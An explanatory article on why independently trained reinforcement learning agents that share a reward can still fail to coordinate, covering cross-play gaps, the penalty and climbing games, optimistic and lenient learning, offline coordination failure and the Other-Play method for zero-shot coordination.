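# Why shared reward does not guarantee that independently trained agents coordinate

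## What a shared reward settles and what it leaves open

Reinforcement learning trains computer programs by trial and error. The program, called an agent, takes actions, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward. Multi-agent reinforcement learning places several agents in one environment. *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Learning* (Du, Leibo and colleagues, 2023) sorts these settings by how the agents' rewards relate. In a cooperative setting, all agents receive the same reward. In a competitive setting, the rewards sum to zero, so one agent's gain is another's loss. In a mixed setting, each agent has its own reward, which partly agrees and partly conflicts with the others'.

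When agents share a reward, none can profit at another's expense, so none has a reason to deceive, threaten or hold back. They can still fail to choose actions that fit together. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) calls this failure miscoordination and measures it by how far agents with one clear common objective fall short of the best result open to them. The definition covers only agents with identical goals, such as members of a team that wins or loses together. Two agents that each want a prize only one can win have symmetrical goals, so they fall outside it.

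### Games, policies and conventions

In a common-payoff game, every agent receives the same reward for each joint outcome. Sokota, Lockhart and colleagues (2021), in *Solving Common-Payoff Games with Approximate Policy Iteration*, prefer this term to "cooperative game", which already has a different meaning in cooperative game theory. A policy is a rule that maps what an agent has observed to what it does. A joint policy consists of one policy for each agent.

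The standard model for games that run over many steps is the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. At each step the environment is in some state, such as the positions of two robots and the parcels they must move. Each agent receives an observation, which may reveal only part of that state, and chooses an action based on its own observations and actions so far. The agents' actions, together with chance, determine the next state and a single reward that goes to all of them. "Decentralised" refers to the separate choices, "partially observable" to the limited view, and "Markov" to the assumption that the next state depends only on the current state and actions.

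The score of a joint policy is its expected return, J. For two agents with policies π₁ and π₂,

J(π₁, π₂) = E[R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + …]

Here R₀, R₁ and so on are the shared rewards at successive steps, E is the average over chance, and γ is a discount factor below 1 that gives later rewards less weight. Some papers, including *ConventionPlay* (Sriraman, Vasilaki and Loftin, 2026), drop the discount and add up the rewards over an episode of fixed length. Either way, J depends on the whole joint policy, so a single agent's policy has no return until we specify its partner.

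An equilibrium is a joint policy from which no single agent gains by changing its own policy alone. In a common-payoff game, the best joint policy is always an equilibrium, because any change that raised one agent's reward would raise everyone's, and the joint policy would not have been the best. But a game can also have equilibria that yield far less reward than its best joint policy.

A convention is one of several workable ways to coordinate, and it succeeds only if the partner follows it too. Fukushima and Puphal (2026), in *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions in Humans and AI Agents*, trace the idea to the philosopher David Lewis. The usual example is driving on the right. Sriraman and colleagues use the example of a common language to point out that a bilingual speaker can follow more than one convention, depending on the partner. They also point out that some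 conventions are better than others, so a pair can coordinate perfectly on an inferior one.

### Two meanings of "independently trained"

Independent learners are agents that learn at the same time in the same environment, each treating the others as part of that environment. Du and colleagues give two reasons this is hard. First, whenever one agent improves its policy, the environment changes for the others, so each agent is learning about an environment that keeps changing. Second, the shared reward is a single number, so when one agent acts well and another badly, they cannot tell from the reward which of them earned it.

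Independently trained agents that share a reward can still end up with a poor joint policy. Sokota and colleagues point out that even improving one agent at a time, with its teammates held fixed, can stop arbitrarily far below the best return, although it is sure to reach an equilibrium. They also tested several algorithms on six games small enough to solve exactly. Independent Q-learning, in which each agent keeps its own running estimate of what each action is worth, solved only three, even after the researchers tried nine settings of its parameters. A version of Q-learning that plans for the whole team from the information all the agents publicly share solved all six, so a learning algorithm could find good joint policies even in the games where independent Q-learning failed.

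Agents trained in separate runs first meet when they are tested. Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, give the example of autonomous vehicles from several manufacturers that meet in traffic every day. They use "zero-shot coordination" to mean coordinating with an unfamiliar partner without having practiced together or agreed on a particular policy. In their version of the problem, the designers may agree on a learning algorithm beforehand, but each trains a full joint policy alone. Each designer then keeps one agent from that policy and discards the rest, and the kept agents play together.

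When independent learners fail to coordinate, someone who knows the best possible reward can detect the failure from their low training reward. Separately trained agents may each come from a run that reached the highest possible reward, so a failure to coordinate appears only when they are paired with new partners.

### Two good pairs, one bad pair

A game with two buttons shows how this happens. Two agents each press A or B at the same time and cannot confer beforehand. Both receive the reward shown in the table.

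| | Second agent presses A | Second agent presses B |
|---|---|---|
| First agent presses A | 1 | 0 |
| First agent presses B | 0 | 1 |

In their game theory course, Jackson, Leyton-Brown and Shoham use the same matrix to model two drivers who must each choose a side of the road.

Training to maximise J(π₁, π₂) can produce either of two optimal pairs of policies, (A, A) or (B, B), each of which earns 1. Suppose one training run produces (A, A) and another produces (B, B). If we pair the first agent from the first run with the second agent from the second run, they press A and B and earn 0. Neither agent is defective, since each earns the maximum with the partner it trained with. But the objective scores pairs of policies, and combining agents from two good pairs need not give a good pair.

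More training would not help, because both runs have already reached the maximum. The reward also gives no reason to prefer A to B, since swapping the two labels leaves every entry in the table unchanged. Something outside the reward has to determine which one a run learns, such as the random numbers training starts with. *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues, 2021) describes robots that avoid a collision by swerving left or right. Each training run settles on one side at random, so robots from different runs crash half the time.

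The button game has one more equilibrium, in which each agent chooses by tossing its own fair coin. Against such a partner, either button gives an average reward of 1/2, so neither agent can improve alone. Two strangers could reliably arrive at this equilibrium, but its average reward is half that of either convention.

Nothing like this happens in two-player zero-sum games, the class that includes chess, Go and two-player poker. *Equilibrium Play Without Mutual Knowledge of Rationality* (2026) credits John von Neumann with the basic result of 1928: every finite game of this kind has strategies that secure the best guaranteed payoff, and the players can interchange them freely. Murhekar and Sharma (2023), in *Nash Equilibria of Two-Player Matrix Games Repeated Until Collision*, give a short proof. Let one player choose x to make a payoff f as large as possible, while the opponent chooses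 y to make it as small as possible. Suppose (x₁, y₁) and (x₂, y₂) are both equilibria. At the first, the maximiser cannot gain by switching to x₂, nor the minimiser by switching to y₂, so

f(x₂, y₁) ≤ f(x₁, y₁) ≤ f(x₁, y₂)

At the second, the same reasoning gives

f(x₁, y₂) ≤ f(x₂, y₂) ≤ f(x₂, y₁)

Joined together, the two lines begin and end with f(x₂, y₁), so all four payoffs must be equal. The recombined pairs are also equilibria. Against y₂, for instance, x₂ earns the maximiser as much as any strategy can, and x₁ earns the same. A similar argument applies to the minimiser.

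In a common-payoff game both players want f to be large, so the right-hand inequality in each line reverses. The inequalities then imply only that f(x₁, y₂) and f(x₂, y₁) are no greater than the payoff of either equilibrium. They set no lower bound on these two values, which are both 0 in the button game.

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* notes that an equilibrium strategy in a two-player zero-sum game guarantees a minimum payoff whatever the opponent does. A developer can therefore produce a strong player without knowing whom it will face. The best-known successes of training an agent against a copy of itself come from these games, so they are weak evidence that the same method will produce good teammates.

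### Self-play, cross-play and the gap between them

In self-play, agents train and play with the same partners, often copies of themselves. The self-play score is the reward that policies earn with the partners they were trained with, and the cross-play score is the reward that policies from different training runs earn when paired. Let run a produce the joint policy (a₁, a₂) and run b produce (b₁, b₂), where the subscript marks which role the policy plays. Then, in the form that Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026), in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, use,

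SP(a) = J(a₁, a₂)

XP(a, b) = ½ [J(a₁, b₂) + J(b₁, a₂)]

The second formula averages the scores from the two ways of assigning roles, since these scores can differ when the roles are different. With S training runs, researchers pair the first agent from each run with the second agent from every run and record the scores in an S-by-S table. The mean self-play score is the average of the S diagonal entries, and the mean cross-play score is the average of the other S(S − 1) entries. The self-play–cross-play gap is the mean self-play score minus the mean cross-play score.

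A large gap indicates that the agents rely on conventions particular to their own run. Fukushima and Puphal stress that it does not identify those conventions. It also does not show where in the game the agents used them. A small gap is a good result only if the scores are high, since agents that play badly with everyone also have a small gap. Wolski and colleagues therefore discarded 11 of their 22 implementations for weak self-play before making any comparisons.

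The expected gap between self-play and cross-play scores depends on how many equally good conventions a game has. Suppose there are k, and a pair of agents earns V if they share a convention and nothing if they don't. Each training run lands on one of the k conventions at random, with equal probability and independently of the other runs. Two runs both land on a given convention with probability 1/k², so the probability that they match on any of the k conventions is k × 1/k² = 1/k. The expected cross-play score is therefore V/k, or 1/k of the self-play score. With two buttons, that is half the self-play score. In Hu and colleagues' game with ten identical levers, the expected reward is 0.1 out of a possible 1.

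These figures are averages over many pairings. Any one pair of agents with fixed conventions earns either V or nothing, so an experiment with few training runs can give a badly misleading mean. Wolski and colleagues found in their experiments that cross-play scores tend to cluster around several values, and they warn that an experiment needs enough runs to capture all the clusters.

The result depends on its assumptions, and changing them can lower or raise the expected reward. It falls if mismatches are penalized. *Expected Return Symmetries* (Muglich, Forkel and colleagues, 2025) considers two people who greet each other with a handshake or a fist bump and receive +1 if they match and −1 if they do not. Random choice then earns 0 on average, where the 1/k rule would give a half. The expected reward rises if runs share a bias. If nine runs in ten land on A, two runs match with probability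 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82. Equal probabilities are the worst case for strangers whose runs all draw from the same distribution. Repetition also helps if the agents can see each other's choices and adapt. Treutlein and colleagues cite a procedure by Craig Boutilier in which agents choose at random among the best actions until they happen to coordinate. With k buttons, the first match takes k rounds on average.

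In *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026), agents from five separate training runs drove about as successfully with one another as with partners from their own run, and this held for every pair of cities tested. So although separate training can make agents coordinate worse, it doesn't always. We would expect this result if the task had only one good convention, or if the common set-up pushed every run towards the same one.

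The other experiment, a case study in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, used two copies of GPT-3.5, a language model now several generations old. The researchers trained one copy to make way for emergency vehicles by pulling to the right, as in the United States, and the other by pulling to the left, as in India. The pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, while models without this extra training failed in 2 of 40. Because the researchers chose opposite rules on purpose, the experiment shows how much a mismatch can harm coordination, but not how often one would arise by chance.

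Most studies train agents "separately" by running the same code several times with different random seeds (the numbers that start a program's random choices), whereas real developers would each write their own code. Wolski and colleagues tested whether this difference matters by varying details of the implementation. The mean cross-play score was 4.89 within one implementation and 4.85 across implementations, a difference well inside the statistical uncertainty. This is reassuring about using different seeds in place of separately written code, but the result comes from one game and one training method, and that method was designed to discourage arbitrary conventions.

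### Payoffs, beliefs and communication

The shared payoffs determine which joint outcomes are good, how many of them there are, and how much reward a mismatch loses. An agent's best action also depends on its beliefs, which are the probabilities it assigns to hidden facts, including what its partner knows and will do. In the button game, an agent should press A exactly when it thinks its partner is more likely than not to press A, but the shared reward does not supply that probability. Communication can remove the need to guess. One agent announces its choice and the other follows, and neither has a reason to lie or deviate because their interests coincide, as *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* observes. However, the message must arrive in time and mean the same thing to both agents, and separately trained agents cannot assume that it will. If one has learned that a flash of light means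 A and the other that it means B, the flash does not help them coordinate. *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) argues that such agents need signals a new partner can recover independently.

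## Learners that settle on a poor joint action: the penalty and climbing games

Independent learners can adapt to each other as they train but can still settle on a joint action far worse than the best one. *The Dynamics of Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems* (Claus and Boutilier, 1998) showed this with two three-by-three games, the penalty game and the climbing game. Researchers still use them as tests. Both appear in *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025), and the climbing game appears in *QSIM* (2026).

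### The penalty game and two kinds of learner

In each of many rounds, two agents choose A, B or C at the same time. One agent picks the row of the table, the other picks the column, and both receive the reward in that cell. Neither knows the rewards at the start.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | k |
| B | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| C | k | 0 | 10 |

The number k is zero or negative and acts as a penalty when one agent chooses A and the other chooses C. The game has two best outcomes, (A, A) and (C, C). But (B, B) is also an equilibrium, because an agent that switches to another action while the other stays with B gets 0 instead of 2.

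Claus and Boutilier studied two kinds of learner, both of which use Q-learning. After taking action a and receiving reward r, the agent revises its estimate Q(a) of what the action is worth:

Q(a) ← Q(a) + λ[r − Q(a)]

The learning rate λ, between 0 and 1, sets how far the estimate moves towards the latest reward. With a small λ, Q(a) stays close to a running average of the rewards that followed a.

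An independent learner keeps three estimates, one for each of its own actions. A joint-action learner observes its partner's choice after each round and keeps nine estimates, one for each cell of the table. It also counts how often the partner has chosen each action b, treats those frequencies as probabilities, and values its own action a at

EV(a) = Σ Pr(b) Q(a, b)

where the sum runs over the partner's three actions. Both kinds of learner then choose an action with probability proportional to e^(value/T). At a high "temperature" T the choice is almost random. As T falls, the agent increasingly takes whichever action it values most.

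The joint-action learner has much more information than the independent learner, but Claus and Boutilier found that it did only modestly better, even in a simple game where the reward is 10 for matching actions and 0 for mismatched ones. This is because EV(a) averages over the partner's choices, and an independent learner learns roughly the same average.

### How exploration hides the best action

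Early in training, the partner acts almost at random. Against such a partner, A and C each earn (10 + 0 + k)/3 on average, while B earns (0 + 2 + 0)/3 = 2/3. B therefore looks better when k is below −8. At k = −100, A and C each average −30.

These averages are correct, and an agent whose partner always acted at random should choose B. But the partner acts at random only because it is still learning. Suppose λ is 0.1, all estimates start at 0, and one agent tries A while the other tries C. Each agent's estimate for the action it tried falls to −10, and it would take seven consecutive rewards of 10 to bring that estimate back above zero. After a few such penalties, both agents favour B. Once one of them mostly chooses B, B is also the other's best reply, and later rewards reinforce the choice.

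Researchers call this relative overgeneralisation. Palmer, Savani and Tuyls (2019), in *Negative Update Intervals in Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, define it as the case where a suboptimal action gets the highest estimated value when each action is paired with arbitrary partner actions. This differs from the caution of agents that know the payoffs but doubt their partner, because the learners here are still finding out what the payoffs are.

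The same penalty matters much less if the partner already favours A. Suppose the partner chooses A except in a fraction ε of rounds, when it picks one of the three actions at random. The expected reward is 10(1 − 2ε/3) + kε/3 for A and 2ε/3 for B. At k = −100, A is the better choice as long as ε is below 30/122, or about a quarter. The outcome therefore depends a lot on which actions the agents happen to favour as exploration dies away.

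Claus and Boutilier varied k from 0 to −100, with 100 trials for each value. The joint-action learners became less likely to reach one of the two best outcomes as the penalty grew, and Claus and Boutilier describe convergence to (B, B) at k = −100 as virtually assured. They plot results only for joint-action learners but report the same general pattern for independent learners.

Later experiments suggest that "virtually assured" is too strong. Matignon, Laurent and Le Fort-Piat (2012), in *Independent reinforcement learners in cooperative Markov games*, trained independent Q-learners at k = −100 with several schedules for lowering the temperature T. Each schedule started at T = 5,000 and multiplied T by a fixed factor after every round. They ran 1,000 trials of 3,000 rounds each.

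| Factor applied to T each round | Trials that reached a best joint action |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0% |
| 0.99 | 61.7% |
| 0.995 | 84% |
| 0.997 | 96.6% |
| 0.998 | 73.4% |

The slowest schedule probably did worse because the trial ended too soon. T was still about 12 after 3,000 rounds, which is more than the best reward. The payoffs were the same in every row, so the penalty alone does not determine whether the learners fail. But finding a good schedule took trial and error, and a schedule that works in one game may not work in another.

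### The climbing game

The second game has a single best outcome, (A, A).

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 11 | −30 | 0 |
| B | −30 | 7 | 6 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 5 |

Matignon and colleagues calculate that, against a random partner, the row agent's actions A, B and C earn −6.33, −5.67 and 1.67 on average, and the column agent's earn −6.33, −7.67 and 3.67. Both agents therefore begin by favouring C, and earn 5.

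(C, C) is not an equilibrium. The row agent discovers that B yields 6 while the column agent is still choosing C, so it switches. The column agent then does better with B as well, which raises the reward to 7. The agents stay at (B, B) because an agent that moves to A alone gets −30. The learners in Claus and Boutilier's experiment followed this path, and their reward rose at every step but ended at 7 instead of 11.

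Claus and Boutilier also argue that both kinds of learner will almost surely reach an equilibrium if the learning rate shrinks at a suitable pace, the agents keep trying every action, and their exploration gradually fades. This guarantee does not cover which equilibrium they reach, and reaching it can take a long time. Each step of the climb requires one agent to explore while the other stays put, and exploration becomes rarer as training goes on. A joint-action learner must also see enough new behaviour to outweigh all the past actions it has counted. It may even have learned that (A, A) gives a reward of 11 and still choose B, because it predicts from those counts that its partner will choose B.

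### Is this credit assignment, a moving target or noise?

Matignon and colleagues identify five coordination problems for independent learners, including Pareto-selection, non-stationarity and stochasticity. Pareto-selection is the problem in the button game, where agents that choose actions from different best equilibria do not reach a best equilibrium together. Non-stationarity means that each learner's environment changes as the others learn. Stochasticity means that rewards or transitions vary by chance.

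The "alter-exploration" problem is that one agent's exploration disturbs what the others learn. If each of n agents explores with probability ε, the chance that at least one explores is 1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε = 0.1, that is 19% for two agents and 41% for five.

The last of the five is the shadowed equilibrium. One joint action shadows another if a single agent deviating from the second can bring a lower reward than any single agent deviating from the first. In the climbing game, the reward can fall to −30 when one agent deviates from (A, A), but never below 0 when one agent deviates from (C, C). So (C, C) shadows (A, A), even though (C, C) is not an equilibrium.

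Relative overgeneralisation happens when agents that learn from averages face a shadowed equilibrium. Of the other problems, only exploration helps explain why agents in the climbing game first favour the wrong action. It produces the mismatches that lower the best action's average reward. The game's rewards contain no noise, and it has only one best outcome, so the agents do not have to choose between equally good ones. Non-stationarity is not needed to explain the error, because an agent whose partner always acted at random would face a stable environment and still rank C first.

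Credit assignment is harder to separate. Fulda and Ventura (2007), in *Predicting and Preventing Coordination Problems in Cooperative Q-learning Systems*, treat "action shadowing" as a consequence of it, because an independent learner receives different rewards for different joint actions but records them all under its own action. This is right for independent learners, but joint-action learners also fail, even though they can see exactly which pair of actions brought the penalty. That information doesn't help them if they then average over the past actions of a partner that used to act at random.

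Fulda and Ventura prove that a team of Q-learners behaves optimally if three conditions hold:

1. Each agent learns an individually optimal policy, meaning a best response to what the others do.
2. No agent's individually optimal action rules out every best joint action.
3. There is only one best joint action.

The proof uses the three conditions in order. The first means that each agent takes its individually optimal action, the second that this action is part of some best joint action, and the third that all the agents' actions belong to the same best joint action, so the agents play it. In the climbing game, agents stuck at (B, B) satisfy the first and third conditions but not the second, because an agent that chooses B cannot get the reward of 11. The penalty game violates the third condition for any k below 10.

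The theorem assumes that a joint action that is best for one agent is best for all, although their rewards may otherwise differ. It also assumes that its first condition holds. Q-learning is guaranteed to find an optimal policy for a single agent under suitable conditions, but not when other agents are learning at the same time. The theorem's conditions are sufficient but not necessary, as the 96.6% success rate in the penalty game illustrates.

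### Optimistic, hysteretic and lenient updates

If low rewards come mostly from a partner's experiments, an agent might do better to give them less weight. Lauer and Riedmiller's distributed Q-learning ignores them completely. In a one-step game its update is

Q(a) ← max(Q(a), r)

so each estimate becomes the best reward the agent has ever received for that action. In the climbing game the row agent ends up with 11 for A, 7 for B and 5 for C. The column agent has 11, 7 and 6, so both choose A.

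In the penalty game, A and C can both earn 10, so optimistic agents, which value each action by its best possible reward, have no reason to prefer one over the other. Claus and Boutilier tested joint-action learners that valued actions this way at k = −10, and they did poorly. When Claus and Boutilier multiplied each action's best reward by the estimated probability that the partner would choose the matching action, the agents reached a best outcome every time. Lauer and Riedmiller use a different rule, in which an agent keeps its current action until another has a strictly higher estimate, so the agents stay with the first pair of actions that earns 10. Their algorithm provably finds an optimal joint policy when rewards and transitions are deterministic.

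Hysteretic Q-learning, which Matignon and colleagues had introduced in 2007, is a milder version. It uses one learning rate, α, for rewards above the current estimate and a smaller one, β, for rewards below it:

Q(a) ← Q(a) + α[r − Q(a)] if r ≥ Q(a)

Q(a) ← Q(a) + β[r − Q(a)] if r < Q(a)

In the climbing game with α = 0.1 and β = 0.01, each hysteretic estimate against a random partner settles near the point where the average upward step equals the average downward step. For the row agent, these points are 6.67 for A, 4.76 for B and 4.17 for C. A therefore has the highest estimate, whereas it had the lowest under a plain average.

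A lenient learner starts out optimistic and becomes less so with experience. It keeps a temperature T for each action, separate from the one that controls exploration. When a reward falls below its estimate for the action, the agent ignores the reward with probability 1 − e^(−KT), where K is a constant, and otherwise makes the usual update. T falls each time the agent takes the action. The agent therefore ignores most low rewards early on but takes them fully into account later, when its partner should have stopped exploring.

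Matignon and colleagues compared several of these methods over 500 trials per game, tuning exploration separately for each. They left out leniency because they found its parameters too difficult to tune. The table gives the percentage of trials that reached a best joint action.

| Method | Penalty game, k = 0 | Penalty game, k = −100 | Climbing game | Climbing game, (B, B) noisy | Climbing game, all rewards noisy |
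|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent Q-learning | 100 | 97 | 16 | not tested | not tested |
| Distributed Q-learning | 100 | 100 | 100 | 7 | not tested |
| Hysteretic Q-learning | 100 | 100 | 100 | 82 | 0 |
| Recursive FMQ | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 58 |

In the partly noisy game, (B, B) gives a reward of 14 or 0 with equal probability, for an average of 7. A fully optimistic agent keeps 14 as its estimate for B and chooses B because 14 is more than 11. The hysteretic update has a weaker form of the same bias. With the learning rates above and a partner that always chooses B, its estimate for B settles at about 12.7, which is also more than 11. An optimistic agent cannot distinguish a low reward caused by its partner's exploration from one caused by chance.

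Recursive FMQ is designed to tell them apart by tracking how often an action brings its highest reward. The agent relies on the maximum if that happens nearly every time, and more on the average if it happens rarely. This makes it the most robust method in the table, but it works only in one-step games.

Noise also does more damage as the team grows. Matignon and colleagues extended the penalty game to as many as five agents. With fixed rewards, independent Q-learning succeeded in every trial with five agents. With noisy rewards, it succeeded in 98% of trials with three agents, 6% with four and 10% with five. With five agents, hysteretic learning succeeded in 56% of trials and recursive FMQ in 94%.

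### Relative overgeneralisation in deep learning

In larger tasks, agents cannot store a separate value for every action in every situation, so a neural network estimates the values instead. *Lenient Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2017) applied leniency to such networks. Palmer and colleagues built a version of the climbing game with about 16 million combinations of situation and action, enough to require a neural network. Two simulated firefighters cross a grid, each pick up one piece of equipment, and put out a fire together. Explosives correspond to action A, extinguishers to B and fire blankets to C.

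With fixed rewards, the results resembled those of the small game. Hysteretic agents reached the best outcome when β was half of α, but settled on the fire blankets when β was nine tenths of α, which is close to plain averaging. Noisy rewards led even the more optimistic hysteretic agents towards worse equipment. Lenient agents coped better, but struggled when all rewards were noisy and the agents chose in separate rooms. They also had limited success once randomly moving civilians blocked their paths. Palmer and colleagues describe a dilemma in which agents that stay lenient for too long are misled by lucky rewards, while agents that stop too early go back to averaging.

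Letting the agents watch each other choose often helped. One agent could then wait, see what the other picked up, and match it. Hysteretic agents with β set to 0.7 or 0.9 times α found the best policy many times when they could see their partner's choice, but only twice when they could not. The most reliable method discarded episodes whose total reward fell below the range expected from coordinated play. This method required the researchers to specify in advance which choices counted as separate actions.

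Deep Q-learning tends to overestimate values, and *Optimistic Multi-Agent Policy Gradient* (2023) reports that optimistic updates can make this worse. It also reports that hysteretic updates failed to improve the underlying methods in its experiments. The paper therefore applies optimism to policy-gradient methods, which adjust the policy directly. *Optimistic ε-Greedy Exploration for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses optimism to decide what to explore. Additional networks estimate the highest return each action can achieve, and the agents try the promising actions more often.

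Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Optimism as Risk-Seeking in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, give optimism a mathematical basis. In one version of their method, the average reward gives way to

(1/c) log E[e^(cr)]

where a larger c puts more weight on high rewards and a c near zero gives the ordinary average. In the penalty game with k = −100, a random partner and c = 1, this makes A worth about 8.9 and B about 1.1. They report that the approach coordinated more reliably on cooperative benchmarks than both ordinary learners and earlier optimistic methods. But the formula also values an even chance of 14 or 0 at about 13.3, so it would make the same mistake in the noisy climbing game. Their decentralised algorithm likewise rests on a result that assumes transitions without chance.

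### Learning from recorded data

Agents can also fail in offline learning, where they learn from a fixed set of recordings. Developers use it where experimenting would be dangerous or expensive. *Coordination Failure in Cooperative Offline MARL* (Tilbury, Formanek and colleagues, 2024) examines a common approach in which each agent learns the best response to the actions its teammates took in the recordings. Those teammates may behave quite differently from the ones it is now learning alongside.

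In their main example, two agents each choose a number, x and y, and the shared reward is the product xy, so the agents do well if both numbers are large and have the same sign. To increase the reward from their current position, the agents should move x in the direction of y's current sign, and y in the direction of x's. The offline method instead moves x in the direction of the average recorded y, and y in the direction of the average recorded x.

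Tilbury and colleagues sampled the recorded actions uniformly between −1 and 1. By chance, the average x was −0.02 and the average y was 0.04. The positive average of y pushed x upwards and the negative average of x pushed y downwards, so their product drifted towards large negative values from all three starting points tested. The agents knew the reward function perfectly, so a better estimate of the rewards would not have helped. Agents that can still act in the environment recover from this because they gain new experience of what their teammates do now.

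More varied data can even make the result worse. In another of their games, with two equally good peaks, the researchers centred the recordings on one peak. The agents found that peak only when the recordings did not vary at all, and they ended further from it as the spread increased. *Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning via Sequential Score Decomposition* (2025) describes a related failure, in which the data contain several good ways of working together and each agent learns its part of a different one.

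Tilbury and colleagues address this by sampling recordings more often when the recorded actions are close to what the agents currently do. In the two-peak game, they found that this led the agents to the peak on every dataset they tried, and they also report gains in a simulated running robot controlled by two agents. The method requires a suitable measure of closeness, which is hard to find when there are many possible actions. *Oryx* (2025) instead updates the agents one after another, so each accounts for the actions its teammates have already chosen.

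Hedman, Tessera and colleagues (2026) explain in *CODA* that collecting more recordings would not be enough, because even data that include everything the current team might do still show teammates acting as they did in the past. *CODA* trains a generative model on the recordings and uses it to produce artificial episodes that resemble the current team's behaviour, generating new ones as the agents change. The researchers report that this resolves the failures in these simple games and performs strongly on simulated robots. However, the episodes only approximate the current team's behaviour, because the method deliberately keeps them close to the original data.

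## Many equally good choices: the lever game

With the ten identical levers described earlier, two strangers match one time in ten. Hu and colleagues then lowered the reward for matching on one lever from 1 to 0.9. Matching on any of the other nine still gives a reward of 1, and a mismatch gives nothing.

Agents trained by self-play settle on one of the nine levers worth 1. Two agents from separate runs then match with probability 1/9, so they earn about 0.11 on average. They would earn 0.9 if both pulled the odd lever. If all ten levers were worth 1, agents from separate runs could expect at most 0.1, so making one lever slightly worse raises their best expected reward to 0.9.

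Hu and colleagues ran the game with 30 random seeds. Self-play agents earned a reward of 1 in training but failed to coordinate with agents from other runs. Agents trained with Other-Play, the researchers' method, earned 0.9 both in training and with agents from other runs.

### When the odd option is better

Suppose m identical levers pay 1 and a single odd lever pays u. Strangers have no shared way to tell the m levers apart, so the best they can do among those levers is choose at random and earn 1/m. The odd lever is better whenever

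u > 1/m

The odd lever is the better choice if it is worth more than about 0.11 when there are nine identical levers, or more than 0.5 when there are two.

Strangers also gain nothing by mixing the two approaches. If each pulls the odd lever with probability q and otherwise picks one of the others at random, their expected reward is

uq² + (1 − q)²/m

This curve bends upwards, so its highest point is at q = 0 or q = 1.

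The odd lever is a good choice only if the partner chooses it too. Treutlein and colleagues consider an agent trained to respond as well as possible to a population of self-play agents. None of those partners pulls the odd lever, so the agent should pick one of the nine others, even though its expected reward is only 0.11.

Reasoning step by step about what a partner will do does not lead to the odd lever either. Against a partner that picks among all ten levers at random, a lever worth 1 earns 0.1 on average and the odd lever earns 0.09, so an agent that expects such a partner pulls a lever worth 1. An agent that expects to be paired with that agent also pulls a lever worth 1, and so on. Economists call this level-k reasoning. Hu and colleagues trained agents in a similar way to play the card game Hanabi, and the agents coordinated poorly with strangers. They write that this result is unsurprising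 in hindsight, since the approach would fail in the lever game.

### What counts as a symmetry

A symmetry is a relabelling of states, observations and actions that leaves the game and its rewards unchanged. Let φ be a relabelling that gives each item exactly one new label. It is a symmetry if, for every state s, joint action a, next state s′ and observation o,

P(φ(s′) | φ(s), φ(a)) = P(s′ | s, a)

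R(φ(s), φ(a)) = R(s, a)

O(φ(o) | φ(s), φ(a)) = O(o | s, a)

Here P is the probability of the next state, R the reward, and O the probability of an observation. Hu and colleagues give the example of a robot that must reach the middle of a room. If we flip the room top to bottom and swap the actions "up" and "down", the robot faces the same task.

Every reordering of the nine levers worth 1 is a symmetry of the lever game, so the game has 9! = 362,880 symmetries. Swapping one of these levers with the odd lever is not a symmetry, because it changes the rewards.

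A relabelling can also turn one policy into another. If the policy π pulls lever 3 and the relabelling φ swaps levers 3 and 7, then φ(π) pulls lever 7. As with the two buttons, the two policies are equally good in self-play but earn nothing when paired with each other.

### How Other-Play works

Self-play looks for the joint policy with the highest return J(π₁, π₂). Other-Play instead maximises the average return when the partner's policy has been randomly relabelled:

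J_OP(π) = E[J(π₁, φ(π₂))]

The average weights all the game's symmetries φ equally. If both agents pull lever 3, they score 1 under the self-play objective but only 1/9 under this one, because the relabelled partner is equally likely to pull any of the nine levers. If both pull the odd lever, they score 0.9 under both objectives, because no symmetry moves that lever.

Training works as follows:

1. The researchers give the training program the game's symmetries.
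2. At the start of each episode, the program draws a random symmetry for each agent, independently of the other agent's.
3. Throughout the episode, it translates what each agent observes into that agent's labels, and translates the agent's actions back into the original ones.
4. The agents receive their shared reward, and an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm updates their policies.
5. The program draws new symmetries for the next episode.

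The formula relabels only one agent, while the program relabels both. The result is the same because relabelling both agents in the same way never changes their return, so only the difference between their labels matters. Developers can add this procedure to any algorithm that trains by self-play. Hu and colleagues added it to an existing Hanabi program by shuffling the card colours, and it raised the scores of agents from different runs.

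### Why designers might agree on it

Hu and colleagues argue that Other-Play is the best learning rule for designers to share, where a learning rule is a procedure that takes a game and returns a policy. If the designers have no labels in common, a rule has no basis for choosing π over φ(π), so it must return every relabelled version of a policy with equal probability. When two designers use the same rule, their agents therefore behave like two independently relabelled copies of some joint policy π. The average return of such copies is J_OP(π), which Other-Play maximises.

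"'Other-Play' for Zero-Shot Coordination" concludes that no other rule shared by both designers can earn more than Other-Play, and that a designer whose partner uses Other-Play cannot gain by switching to another rule.

The argument holds only if the designers agree on the rule beforehand, know the game and all its symmetries, and cannot use labels. If every lever had a number that both designers could read, they could agree on "lever 1" and earn 1 instead of 0.9.

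### When Other-Play has several solutions

Treutlein and colleagues found that the proof also assumes Other-Play has only one best solution. They give a counterexample with two levers and two rounds. In each round, the agents earn 1 if they pull the same lever and −1 if they do not. Before the second round, each agent sees which lever its partner pulled.

The agents can only guess in the first round, so their expected reward there is 0. If they happen to match, they can match again either by both repeating their choice or by both switching to the other lever. If they did not match, they guess again. Both policies have an expected total of

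0 + ½ × 1 + ½ × 0 = ½

and both are optimal under Other-Play. But if one agent repeats and the other switches, every match in the first round leads to a mismatch in the second, and the expected total is −½. If half of all training runs learn each policy, strangers earn 0 on average. They would do equally well by guessing in both rounds.

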